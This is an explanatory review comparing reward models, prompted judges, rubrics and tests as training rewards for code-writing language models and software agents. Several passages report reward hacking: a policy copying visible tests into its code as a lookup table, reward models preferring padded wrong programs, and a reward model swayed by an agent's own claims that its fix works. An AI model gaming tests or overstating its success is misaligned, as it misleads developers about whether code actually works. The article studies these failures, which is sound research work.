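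Two papers compare reward models with tests. *CodeScaler* compares its own reward model with tests and with two older reward models. One of the older models is AceCodeRM, which *AceCoder* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had already compared with tests on other policies. The table also includes TraceLift, whose judges score plans, and the larger prompted judge that Plesner and colleagues used in place of running tests. All the problems are self-contained, usually a single function or a short program. The figures are pass@1 in percent, averaged over several benchmarks, except in the last row, which gives the share of tests passed minus a penalty for bad formatting.

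| Judge | What it sees | Policy | Before | Trained with the judge | Trained on tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler-8B, reward model | Problem, code | Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.0 | 38.6 | 37.0 |
| CodeScaler-8B, reward model | Problem, code | Qwen3-14B-Base | 31.8 | 43.4 | 39.1 |
| AceCodeRM-7B, reward model | Problem, code | Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.0 | 33.2 | 37.0 |
| AceCodeRM-7B, reward model | Problem, code | Qwen3-14B-Base | 31.8 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
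| Skywork-Reward-V2, general reward model | Problem, code | Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.0 | 29.3 | 37.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, general reward model | Problem, code | Qwen3-14B-Base | 31.8 | 35.1 | 39.1 |
| AceCodeRM-7B, reward model | Problem, code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| AceCodeRM-7B, reward model | Problem, code | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
| AceCodeRM-7B, reward model | Problem, code | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |
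| TraceLift's reward model, plus tests | Problem, plan | Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5 | 54.9 | 52.3 |
| Prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, plus tests | Problem, plan | Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5 | 51.5 | 52.3 |
| Prompted Qwen3-30B-A3B | Code, tests | Qwen3 8B | 48.7 | 87.1 | 90.0 |

The experiments used different benchmarks, so figures are comparable only within a row. None of these judges saw reference code. Every policy improved during training, but this proves little because random rewards can sometimes improve a policy too. The judge outperformed tests in four of the twelve rows.

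### A reward model that learned from tests

CodeScaler-8B needs no tests to score a program, but building its training data required many. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on DeepCoder, a set of about 24,000 problems, each with at least five tests and an official solution that passes them. They used test results as the reward and kept the programs the model wrote during training. They discarded the programs from the first 100 of the 250 steps and built 52,574 pairs from the rest, each with one program that passed every test and one that failed at least one.

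They then trained Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing general-purpose reward model, on these pairs with the usual pairwise loss. They also added mismatched examples, about 30% of the data, in which the worse program was a solution to a different problem. Adding these examples lowered the reward model's average score for irrelevant programs from −6.9 to −14.9. This makes it harder for a policy to earn a reward with neat code that solves an easier problem than the one it was given.

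During the policy's training, an extraction step comes before the reward model. The answer must contain a single code block, and the code in it must parse. An answer that fails either condition gets a reward of 0. For any other answer, the reward is

$$R = \ln(1 + e^{z})$$

where z is the reward model's raw score. This function is always positive, so code that parses always outranks code that doesn't. It hardly changes high scores. Correct programs had an average raw score of 10.94, which stays at 10.94, and wrong ones averaged 3.77, which becomes 3.79. A score of −14.9 becomes less than a millionth. A program for the wrong problem therefore earns almost as little as one that doesn't parse. Li and colleagues paid half the reward for any patch that compiled, but here a program gets almost nothing just for parsing.

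The parse check mattered most early in training, when the share of invalid answers rose to between 30% and 37%. By step 250, the share had fallen to about 7% for the 8B policy and 1.3% for the 14B policy. Adding the extraction step and the reward formula to the original Skywork model raised the 8B policy's average from 29.3% to 32.0%. Replacing Skywork with CodeScaler-8B raised it to 38.6%, so most of the improvement came from what the reward model had learned.

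### Why a learned score might beat the tests behind it

On DeepCoder's problems, the reward model had learned from the same tests that the competing run used directly. The policy trained on the reward model's scores still did better, by 1.6 points at 8B and 4.2 points at 14B. *CodeScaler* attributes this to the finer grading of the scores. Qwen3-8B-Base solved 5.35% of problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces per attempt. If it had that chance of solving every problem, 64% of groups of eight attempts would contain no correct program, and the policy would learn nothing from them under a pass-or-fail reward. A reward model still ranks the eight programs, so the policy can learn from them if the nearly correct ones are ranked first.

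This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate it from other explanations. The competing run rewarded only programs that passed every test. The comparison doesn't include a run with partial credit for each test passed, which would also have produced graded rewards. Finer grading doesn't obviously explain why the 14B policy's biggest lead was on MBPP, the easiest of the four benchmarks. The test-trained policy may have done badly there. It scored 75.5% on MBPP, while the same model scored 78.4% and 77.5% after training on tests from two other problem sets. Without MBPP, the reward model's lead at 14B would be 3.6 points.

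The tables give no error bars. An early section of the paper gives much lower averages for what appear to be the same 8B runs, such as 14.4 instead of 37.0 for tests, although it ranks the rewards in the same order. However, the researchers repeated the comparison on two more problem sets, KodCode and rStarCoder. The reward model had the higher average in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 4.2 points, so its consistent lead is unlikely to be luck.

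However, the comparisons on KodCode and rStarCoder gave the reward model an advantage. Language models wrote the problems and tests in both sets, while the reward model had learned from DeepCoder's more carefully checked tests, which the competing runs never used. In an ablation that removes this advantage, the researchers trained a second reward model on programs and test results from KodCode, then used each reward model to train Qwen3-8B-Base on rStarCoder's problems. The first row of this table comes from the main experiment.

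| Reward on rStarCoder's problems | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| rStarCoder's own tests | 23.3 | 29.4 | 13.2 |
| Reward model that learned from KodCode | 23.8 | 28.2 | 11.6 |
| Reward model that learned from DeepCoder | 24.5 | 30.8 | 16.0 |

The reward model trained on KodCode did worse than ordinary tests on two of the three benchmarks, so much of CodeScaler-8B's lead on synthetic problems probably came from the better tests used to train it.

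A developer who has DeepCoder's tests could also train the policy directly on them. This gave 37.0% for the 8B policy, more than with the reward model on KodCode (35.3%) or rStarCoder (36.1%). For the 14B policy it gave 39.1%, slightly less than the 39.4% and 40.6% with the reward model.

### Adding problems without tests

The researchers had GPT-4o write 20,000 problems without tests and added them to DeepCoder's 24,000. After training on the combined set with CodeScaler-8B as the judge, the 8B policy scored 39.6%, which is 14.6 points above the untrained model. Training on DeepCoder's problems alone had already brought it to 38.6%, so the added problems account for only about one point of the gain featured in the paper's abstract. Adding them also slightly lowered the score on CodeContests.

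The older reward models worked poorly with the larger set. With Skywork, the policy's answers became extremely long and training collapsed. Training did not collapse with AceCodeRM, but performance declined throughout.

CodeScaler-8B seems to have been harder to exploit. The researchers extended one 8B run on DeepCoder from 250 to 650 steps, and both the reward model's score and pass@1 kept rising. This is better evidence than a high score on a fixed test set, but the reward model has a weakness that a policy could learn to exploit. The programs it scored highest in each group were on average 28% longer and contained 37% more algorithmic keywords when they were wrong than when they were correct.

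One of the paper's examples asks for the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that moves all the black balls in a row to the right. A correct 278-character program scored 4.0. An incorrect 661-character program with a comment on almost every step scored 7.5, although it counted the swaps needed to move the black balls to the left. For one black ball followed by two white ones, it returns 0 instead of 2. A longer training run might teach the policy to pad its code, so developers should track program length as well as the score.

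Larger judges also produced better policies. With reward models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the 8B policy reached 35.4%, 37.2% and 38.6%, so the 4B judge was enough to match training with tests. A judge's skill at selecting programs was a poor predictor of its value in training. Skywork was better than the 4B model at choosing the best of eight programs (41.2% against 39.8%), but the policy trained on Skywork's scores did much worse, even with the parse check.

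### AceCoder's mixed results

Zeng and colleagues used language models to produce tests more cheaply. GPT-4o-mini rewrote about 124,000 programming questions and wrote around 20 tests for each. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct then wrote one program per question, and the researchers deleted every test that this program failed. They also dropped any question with fewer than five remaining tests, leaving about 87,000 questions with an average of 16 tests each.

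This filter keeps the tests that agree with one model's program, even if that program is wrong. If the program had the remainder bug, the filter would delete a correct test containing a negative odd number and could keep an incorrect one. Filtering still seems to have helped. When choosing among 16 programs by Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model trained after filtering picked a correct one 47.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% without the filter.

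Zeng and colleagues trained AceCodeRM on pairs of programs for the same question. The better program had to pass more than 80% of the tests and beat the worse one's pass rate by more than 40 percentage points. They left out programs that passed no tests, because many had failed over a small syntax error or a missing package. AceCodeRM therefore got little training in giving broken code low scores. This may partly explain why it did worse than CodeScaler-8B, which was trained on every kind of failure and scored only code that parsed.

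The looser definition of a good program is another possible reason, but the evidence for it is weak. When *CodeScaler* counted programs that passed over 70% of the tests as good, the trained policy's average fell from 38.6% to 37.9%. Most of that fall came from MBPP. On the two contest benchmarks, CodeContests and Codeforces, the looser definition raised results by one to two points.

Zeng and colleagues used Reinforce++, an algorithm without a value function, to train three policies on the hardest quarter of their questions. Rewards from AceCodeRM led to a score 0.6 points higher than rewards from tests for one policy, 0.6 lower for another and 3.2 lower for the third. The two smaller differences could easily be noise.

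The third policy, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base, had no instruction training beforehand. With AceCodeRM's reward, its HumanEval score rose from 61.6% to 83.5%, but it got worse on four of the nine measures, including LiveCodeBench, where its score fell from 28.7% to 25.7%. The copy rewarded for passing tests got worse on only one measure, by 0.2 points. Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking, which would fit these results, but they don't show what the policy learned to do.

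The large gain on HumanEval is weak evidence for either reward, because much of it may have come from the model learning how to respond to a request at all. Training on tests raised the score to 84.1% within about 80 steps, and the instruction-trained version of the same model scores 91.5%.

AceCodeRM improved scores more when it was used to select programs than when it was used for training. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 55.2% with its usual single answer and 57.8% when AceCodeRM selected the best of 64 programs. Training the same model with AceCodeRM as the reward raised the average to only 55.3%, perhaps because the model adapted to AceCodeRM's mistakes.

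### Tests can mislead a policy too

Rewards from tests need the same scrutiny as rewards from judges. For example, the tests may miss hard cases. rStarCoder used QwQ-32B to write 16 solutions to each synthetic problem and kept a test only if most of the solutions agreed on the answers. This filter tends to remove difficult inputs.

In an example from *CodeScaler*, a program must count the ways to plant a flowerbed of 2n − 2 spaces with exactly n flowers of the same type in a row, for n between 3 and 30. The tests go up to only n = 9, so a program that tries the possible arrangements one by one passes them all. At n = 30, with 58 spaces, the same program would run out of time long before it finished.

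For the 8B policy, training on tests gave an average of 37.0% with DeepCoder, 35.4% with rStarCoder and 33.5% with KodCode. These sets differ in their problems as well as their tests, so the gaps can't be attributed to test quality alone. Still, changing the problem set affected the average more than replacing DeepCoder's tests with CodeScaler-8B.

A policy can also exploit tests it can see. *The Weakest Link* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B on about 4,000 problems from MBPP and APPS. The prompt generally included the problem's tests, and the reward was 1 if the program passed all of them. When trained with GRPO, the policy learned to copy the tests into its code, and its pass@1 reached 92.0% on 500 other MBPP problems. For comparison, the best 14B policy in *CodeScaler*'s experiments scored 82.3% on MBPP, though with different prompts.

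Zimmer and colleagues also report a reasoning success rate, which counts an answer only if it passes the tests and a prompted judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, finds no error in the reasoning. The policy scored 1.8%. It passed the tests on 460 problems, but only 9 of those answers also passed the judge's check.

A program could use copied tests as a lookup table. For the odd-number problem, it would return 12 for [5, 8, 7, 1], 9 for [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] and 0 for the third example, without calculating anything. The prompts used to measure pass@1 also contained the tests, so the 92.0% isn't a held-out result. A lookup table would have failed hidden tests with different inputs. The result is a good reason to hide tests from the policy, but weak evidence for replacing tests with a judge.

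Zimmer and colleagues added a second model to the reward. Their method computes the probability that a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, assigns to each token of the policy's answer. If the geometric mean of these probabilities, counting from the start of the answer, drops below 25% at any point, the policy gets a large penalty instead of the reward from the tests. The larger model counts as a judge because its output enters the reward, but its probabilities measure how natural the answer is, not whether the code works.

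With this judge, pass@1 fell to 45.6% and the reasoning success rate rose to 34.2%. An ordinary penalty for drifting from the larger model gave a pass@1 of 50.4% and a reasoning success rate of 34.0%. The reasoning success rates differ by one problem out of 500, so either method would probably work.

The reasoning success rate depends on a judge's verdicts. A person checked 60 of them, all about mathematics, and agreed with every one. The judge's error rate on code is unknown, though it would have to be very high to explain the difference between 1.8% and 34%.

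### Letting the second model write the tests

Instead of giving a verdict on a program, a second model can suggest an input and let a computer find out what the program does with it. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, train one model to write programs and another to write tests that break them. Their method needs reference code but no existing tests:

1. The policy writes eight programs for a problem.
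2. The test writer reads the problem and one of the programs, then writes sets of five tests aimed at that program's likely weaknesses. Each test has an input and a predicted output.
3. The reference code runs on each input. The system discards tests that crash or repeat an earlier one. If the predicted output is wrong, the reference code's output replaces it.
4. The policy's program runs on the surviving tests, and the share it passes determines its reward.

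The remainder bug shows why writing tests might work better than giving a verdict. Given `math.fmod(x, 2) == 1`, the test writer only has to identify negative numbers as a possible problem and try the list [−3]. The reference returns −3 and the buggy program returns 0, so the program fails the test. The test writer doesn't have to work out the right answer, or even what `math.fmod` returns for −3.

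The system also stores tests that the policy has failed and runs them again when the same problem comes up. If P_old is the share of stored tests that a program passes and P_new is its average share on new tests, the two models' rewards are

$$R_{\text{policy}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{\text{old}} + P_{\text{new}}) \qquad R_{\text{tester}} = \tfrac{1}{2}V + \tfrac{1}{4}(P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}} + 1)$$

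where V is the share of the test writer's tests that were valid, with a correct predicted output. Suppose a program passes 80% of the stored tests and 40% of the new ones, and that four of the five new tests are valid. The policy gets 0.6 and the test writer gets 0.75. If the program had passed 90% of the new tests, the policy would have got 0.85 and the test writer 0.625. The test writer therefore earns more by finding new failures than by writing easy tests. If a single model did both jobs and could see its own code, it could learn to write easy tests and collect the reward for passing them.

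The reference code is essential because it supplies the right outputs for the tests. On a separate benchmark, only 37% of the trained 7B test writer's tests were correct, so without reference code, correct programs would fail many of its tests. A test can still be wrong if the reference code is wrong or if the test writer chooses an input that the problem doesn't allow.

The table shows average scores on HumanEval+, BigCodeBench (a set of more practical tasks) and an extended version of MBPP. The policies are instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder.

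| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 60.8 | 68.4 |
| Existing tests | 56.2 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| One model writes both programs and tests | 55.9 | 64.7 | 70.4 |
| Separate test writer (Code-A1) | 57.0 | 66.2 | 70.7 |

Code-A1 beat the existing tests at every model size, but only by 0.4 to 1.0 points, and the gain was smallest for the largest model. Wang and colleagues call the existing tests human-annotated, but their problems come from KodCode, and *CodeScaler* reports that GPT-4o wrote KodCode's tests. The experiment may therefore compare two kinds of machine-written tests, and Code-A1 might not do as well against tests carefully written by people.

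In ablations on the 1.5B model, the average fell from 57.0% to 55.0% when the test writer couldn't see the policy's program, which is below the result with existing tests. Without the stored failures, it fell to 55.8%. Using tests from the trained test writer as an ordinary fixed set gave 56.8%, so most of the gain over the existing tests seems to come from better tests, and fairly little from adapting them during training.

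*ATGen* (2025) also rewards a policy using tests from a model trained to write them. The policy's reward rose higher, and kept rising for longer, than with tests from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without that training. This doesn't establish that the policy writes more correct code, because the rewards were measured during training on each model's own tests, which may differ in difficulty.

A model's score sometimes identifies correct programs better than a model's tests do. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) compared methods of choosing among a 7B model's programs. Tests by CodeRM-8B, which had learned to write tests by imitating a larger model, selected correct programs less often than a reward model did. They also selected correct programs less often than tests by the 7B model itself, which had been trained to write tests through reinforcement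 learning.

CodeScaler-8B chose among eight programs about as well as CURE, a method that writes and runs tests. It took 0.31 seconds per problem, compared with 3.20 seconds for CURE, which spent about two thirds of that time writing the tests. In large training runs, that difference in time could matter more than a point of accuracy.

### When judges helped, matched tests or hurt

The clearest gains over test-based rewards came from a reward model that was trained with reliable tests and on programs like the policy's own, and that scored only code that parsed. No experiment separates the effects of all three conditions, but the ablations suggest that reliable tests matter most. TraceLift's reward model helped by grading plans while tests still checked the code. Masud and colleagues describe a related method, Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only when the resulting code works.

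Training with AceCodeRM worked about as well as training with tests when the policies already followed instructions well. Those policies improved by less than two points with either reward, so neither could beat the other by much. The large prompted judge that Plesner and colleagues used came within three points of running the tests, but it needed the tests in its prompt. Such a judge could remove the need for a sandbox, but it wouldn't help with code that has no tests.

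Judges did worse than tests when they had little knowledge of code, as with Skywork, or when they gave nearly every answer the same score. AceCodeRM also did worse than tests with all three base models, by 0.9 to 3.8 points. CodeScaler-8B did well with two of the same base models, so the choice of base model can't fully explain AceCodeRM's worse results.

Every judge that beat tests also relied on them. CodeScaler-8B and AceCodeRM learned from test results, and TraceLift kept tests in the reward. The evidence therefore supports using a judge to extend a good set of tests to more problems, though the gains so far are modest. It is much less informative about projects without tests, where a developer would probably use a prompted judge with reference code. The records of the test-trained and judge-trained models that Fetanat examined might have helped here, but they are too incomplete to rank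 the two rewards.

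## Does it work for changes to real repositories?

Most experiments so far used problems that can be solved with one function or a short program. Developers more often need a change to a repository, the collection of files that makes up a software project. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for such work, gives a model a real bug report or feature request, called an issue, and the repository as it stood before a developer resolved it. The model must write a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. A patch counts as correct if it fixes the same failing tests as the developer's patch and the tests that passed before still pass.

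The patches are often small. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had screened for quality, the developers' median patch changes seven lines in one file, although the largest spans 21 files (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026, *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*). Much of the work is probably in finding the right lines. The policy is usually an agent that searches files, edits them and runs commands over dozens of steps, so the record of one attempt can be very long. In an experiment in *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), only 12.5% of the attempts fit within a reward model's 32,000-token limit.

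Each attempt also needs a container, an isolated environment with the repository and the software it depends on. *SWE-World* (2026) reports that repeatedly starting and managing containers takes a lot of memory and storage and often destabilises training. A judge that only reads code removes the need for a final test run, but the agent still needs a container to run its own commands. *SWE-World* replaces the container with a learned model that responds to the agent's actions, and the test run with another that gives the final reward. Errors in either model could mislead the policy.

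The tests are less reliable too. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. According to Gerek and colleagues, it found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests pass only code that matches a detail of the developer's patch, and others check for features that aren't in the issue. OpenAI also found evidence that models had seen the tasks in training, and it stopped reporting its frontier models' scores on the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles new code. They are more useful for comparing rewards on the same starting model, but results on newer benchmarks deserve more weight.

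### Rewarding similarity to the developer's patch

The simplest way to avoid running code is to compare the policy's patch with the developer's as text. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta in *SWE-RL*, without a judge. They collected about 11 million code changes from GitHub and selected high-quality bug fixes for training. The policy, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, received the issue and the full text of the relevant files, along with some files that needed no change. An answer in the wrong format earned a reward of −1. Any other answer earned a score between 0 and 1 for its patch's similarity to the developer's, calculated with a standard Python function. GRPO then compared the rewards of 16 answers to each issue.

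Like all similarity scores, this reward measures resemblance to the reference rather than whether the code works. For the odd-number problem, the function gives the near copy about 0.99 because 76 of the 77 characters match the reference. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage patches that do the same thing in a different way. Requiring an exact match was worse, though. The policy almost never reproduced a developer's patch exactly, so the average reward was still about zero at the end of training.

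The trained model solved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified when it wrote 500 patches for each one, and 33.6% when it wrote 20. Although training didn't require running any code, choosing one patch per issue did, because the choice relied partly on tests that the model had also generated.

In a fairer test of the training, each model received the right files and could submit one patch per issue. The original model solved 5.4% of the issues and the trained one 34.8%. Much of that gain came from learning the answer format, which the original model followed only 12.2% of the time. A version trained by imitation on related data followed the format as reliably as the reinforcement-learning version and solved 29.6%. The lead of about five points over imitation is better evidence that the reward helped than the full gain is, although the two versions also differed in their training data.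 On HumanEval+, which doesn't test changes to repositories, reinforcement learning raised the score from 76.2% to 79.9%.

Similarity may work better as a reward here than on short problems because a patch has to change the right place. A policy that edits the wrong function gets a low score, so it can learn to locate the bug.

### Combining tests with reading

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of choosing among an agent's finished attempts, neither of which was used as a training reward. The agent, a 32B model trained to imitate successful attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task. When they collected 26 attempts per task, at least one was correct for 64.4% of the tasks, which is the most that any method of choosing among them could achieve.

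The first method chose patches by running tests. Another agent explored the repository and wrote new tests for the issue, while the repository's existing tests filtered out patches that broke something. The second method used a reference-free reward model, which read the whole attempt, including the coding agent's comments on its own work, and estimated the probability that it was correct. Choosing by tests solved 43.7% of the tasks, compared with 42.8% for the reward model.

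The two methods failed for different reasons. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the generated tests gave different results for the best-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many didn't reproduce the bug or failed even on the developer's patch. On a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

The reward model could distinguish between attempts more finely, but its scores partly reflected the agent's account of its own work. In one failed attempt on the mathematics library SymPy, its attention was highest on passages where the agent claimed that its fix worked and that it had handled edge cases, and it rated the patch as correct. When Jain, Singh and colleagues trained a reward model on patches alone, its selections solved only 37.6% of the tasks. They infer from this that the original model relied heavily on the agent's thoughts. But with only the thoughts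 removed, the selections still solved 41.4%, so most of the loss seems to come from removing the commands and their output, which can contain real evidence that a patch works.

Combining the methods solved 51.0% of the tasks. For patches that the reward model ranked near the top, the combined score was

$$s = \text{number of tests passed} + p$$

where p is the reward model's probability, between 0 and 1. If three patches pass 7, 7 and 6 tests and have probabilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, their scores are 7.3, 7.8 and 6.9, so the second one wins. The reward model breaks ties but can't overrule a test. Limiting the choice to its top-ranked patches also reduced the damage from harmful tests, and without that limit the result was 49.8%.

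Using this reward model in training would be riskier. The policy writes the thoughts that the reward model reads, so training could make confident claims of success more common whether or not the patches improved. Policies exploited the same kind of weakness in the mathematics experiments.

### Why a good selector can be a bad reward

Shum and colleagues, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba's Qwen Team, found that a reward model can be good at choosing among finished attempts and still fail as a reward for training. They trained two reference-free reward models on 20,000 attempts each. Using the first to choose among attempts raised the share of solved tasks by 4.7 percentage points, and using the second raised it by 4.5. In reinforcement learning, rewards from the first led to steady improvement, but training with the second became unstable and collapsed.

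Selection depends only on which attempt gets the highest score, while reinforcement learning uses all the scores. Suppose three correct attempts score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and five wrong ones score 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. Selection picks the attempt that scored 0.9, which is correct. But the average score is 0.55, so GRPO makes four of the five wrong attempts more likely and two of the three correct ones less likely.

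The area under the curve (AUC) measures this broader ability as the chance that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the example, the correct attempt scores higher in only five of the 15 pairs of a correct and a wrong attempt, so the AUC is 0.33. The two reward models' AUCs differed by 0.095.

They also differed in calibration, which is how well a score matches the actual chance of success. If a model gives many attempts a score of 0.9 but only 60% of them are correct, it is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts attempts into groups by score and averages the mismatch:

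$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\,\text{share correct}_m - \text{average score}_m\,\right|$$

where n_m is the number of attempts in group m and n is the total. The first reward model's error was about a third of the second's.

Good calibration does not in general keep the average update unbiased, although Shum and colleagues argue that it does. If half of all attempts succeed, a model that scores every attempt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, yet a policy would learn nothing from it. Errors that raise all the scores in a group equally have no effect in GRPO, so calibration probably matters most when the reward adds the model's score to test results. The size of the score then determines its weight relative to the tests.

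The AUC figures pool attempts from all 500 tasks, so a reward model could do well partly by recognising easy tasks, which wouldn't help in GRPO. The two reward models also had different training data. The first was trained on several sources, with two successes for every failure, and the second on one source, with four failures for every success. The experiment is good evidence that selection results can mislead, but it can't show whether ranking or calibration caused the collapse.

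### A reward model in training

The final model, SWE-RM, was trained on about 100,000 attempts labeled by test results. It has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time, and accepts up to 256,000 tokens. Using SWE-RM to pick one of 32 attempts raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0%, and Qwen3-Coder-Max's from 67.0% to 74.6%.

For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues added its score s to the test result:

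- A patch that passes the tests earns 1 + s.
- A finished patch that fails earns s.
- An unfinished attempt earns s − 0.5.

Since s is between 0 and 1, no failing patch can outrank a passing one. But a failing patch with a score of 0.95 gets almost as much reward as a passing one with a score of 0.05, so an overconfident reward model can nearly cancel the effect of the tests. When every finished patch fails, their order depends only on the reward model's scores.

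A 30B policy trained with this combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when only tests gave the reward. The difference is 15 tasks, with one attempt at each, and could be due to chance. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on other benchmarks. The poorly calibrated model in the last row was trained on only 5,000 attempts.

| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
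|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests + SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Training with the combined reward gave the highest score on all four benchmarks, 1.5 to 2.5 points above training with tests alone. This consistency makes the gain less likely to be a fluke of one benchmark, but each reward appears to have had only one training run, so luck in training could still explain some of the gain.

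On these benchmarks, SWE-RM alone worked about as well as tests as a reward. On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained with SWE-RM alone improved faster at first but finished behind the one trained with the combined reward, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in SWE-RM's scores. These results are weak evidence that a judge makes tests unnecessary, because SWE-RM, like CodeScaler-8B, learned from test results. SWE-RM could still help with repositories that have no usable tests, if what it learned carries over to them.

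### What laboratories say they do

Developers seem to rely mainly on tests, from what they report. Shum and colleagues report that the developers of Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 trained those models with feedback from running code. They present SWE-RM as the first work to train software agents by reinforcement learning with a reward model that doesn't run code.

*SWE-RM* and *SWE-RL* describe research experiments at Alibaba and Meta, which both develop large models. The papers show what laboratories have tried, but they do not establish how either company trains its main products or how widely laboratories use model graders for code. A laboratory's use of a model grader is also not evidence that the grader helps. The measured benefit of adding a model's score is about three points on SWE-bench Verified and somewhat less on newer benchmarks.

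### Comparing only the failures

A judge can also be used only for what the tests don't measure. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the current policy is given a different prompt and judges its own failed attempts at the same task. It reads two attempts at a time and decides which made more progress, for example by searching the right part of the repository. While judging, it can see the developer's patch, which it never sees while solving the task. The records it reads leave out its thoughts from the attempts, which avoids one of the problems in *R2E-Gym*.

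A statistical model turns these choices into a score for each attempt. A passing attempt still earns 1, while a failed one earns between −0.15 and +0.15. When every attempt in a group fails, this limit doesn't keep the updates small, because GRPO's normalisation removes the scale of the rewards. Wu and colleagues also describe an alternative that subtracts the average reward of the other attempts, which keeps the differences small.

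After 270 training steps, Qwen3-14B scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified with the extra reward, compared with 31.0% when trained on tests alone. Qwen3-32B scored 35.5%, compared with 34.4%. On SWE-bench-Live Lite, the extra reward raised the 14B model's score from 7.1% to 8.7% and the 32B model's from 7.7% to 8.6%. The reported variation covers repeated evaluations but not repeated training runs, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

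Wu and colleagues also ran a control that many studies of judges lack. They replaced the judge's rewards with random ones in the same range, and the 14B policy scored 30.9%, no better than with tests alone. The gain therefore probably came from the judge's choices. Having the judge also rank successful attempts did not improve the score further (33.1%).

### Rubrics for a particular repository

Judges usually see only the issue and the patch, so they may not know how the rest of the repository works. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent explore the repository first and write a rubric, a checklist of what a good patch should do. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3. A prompted judge then marks every item as met or not met, without running the patch, and the score is the weighted share that it meets:

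$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where w_i is the weight of item i and s_i is 1 if the patch meets it and 0 otherwise. If a patch meets two items with weights of 3 and 1 but misses one with a weight of 2, it scores 4/6, or about 0.67. The judge is reference-free because neither it nor the agent that writes the rubric sees the developer's patch.

The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved when each method chose among 16 patches by the same model.

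| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Prompted judge without a rubric | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Prompted judge with a rubric | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

Of the methods used alone, rubrics worked best for both models, but combining them with generated tests worked better still. Part of the gain came from exploring the repository. When the same model wrote the rubric from the issue alone, the results fell by 4.0 and 1.4 points.

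Rubric items written with knowledge of the repository are more specific, but they can also be too strict. One rubric required a particular new method in a particular class, so it could penalise a correct patch that solved the problem elsewhere. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 review cases where a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 classed 54% of the failed items as useful, for example because they identified a missed edge case, and the other 46% as redundant, too strict or otherwise unhelpful.

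Gerek and colleagues, at the software company Faros AI, told the agent to write only rubric items that any correct patch could meet, but 9.4% of the developers' own patches still scored below 0.5. Some of those patches may have real shortcomings, and the judge may have misread others, but some rubrics probably still required one particular solution. In training, a bad item would act like a mistake in reference code, because the judge would score every attempt at a task with the same rubric.

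They also tested how well rubric scores rank patches for the same task, which is closer to what GRPO needs than a pooled AUC. Across 400 tasks with both passing and failing patches, the average AUC was 0.826, but on 9% of the tasks the scores ranked patches no better than chance. Ranking was also less accurate when the passing patches didn't resemble the developer's (0.763, compared with 0.872 when they did).

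Rubric scores have had little testing as a reward. Raghavendra and colleagues leave that to future work and expect reward hacking to be one difficulty. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a rubric-based reward model more cautiously, to filter the attempts that an agent learns from. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) goes further by using its reward model in both training and selection, according to Wu and colleagues.

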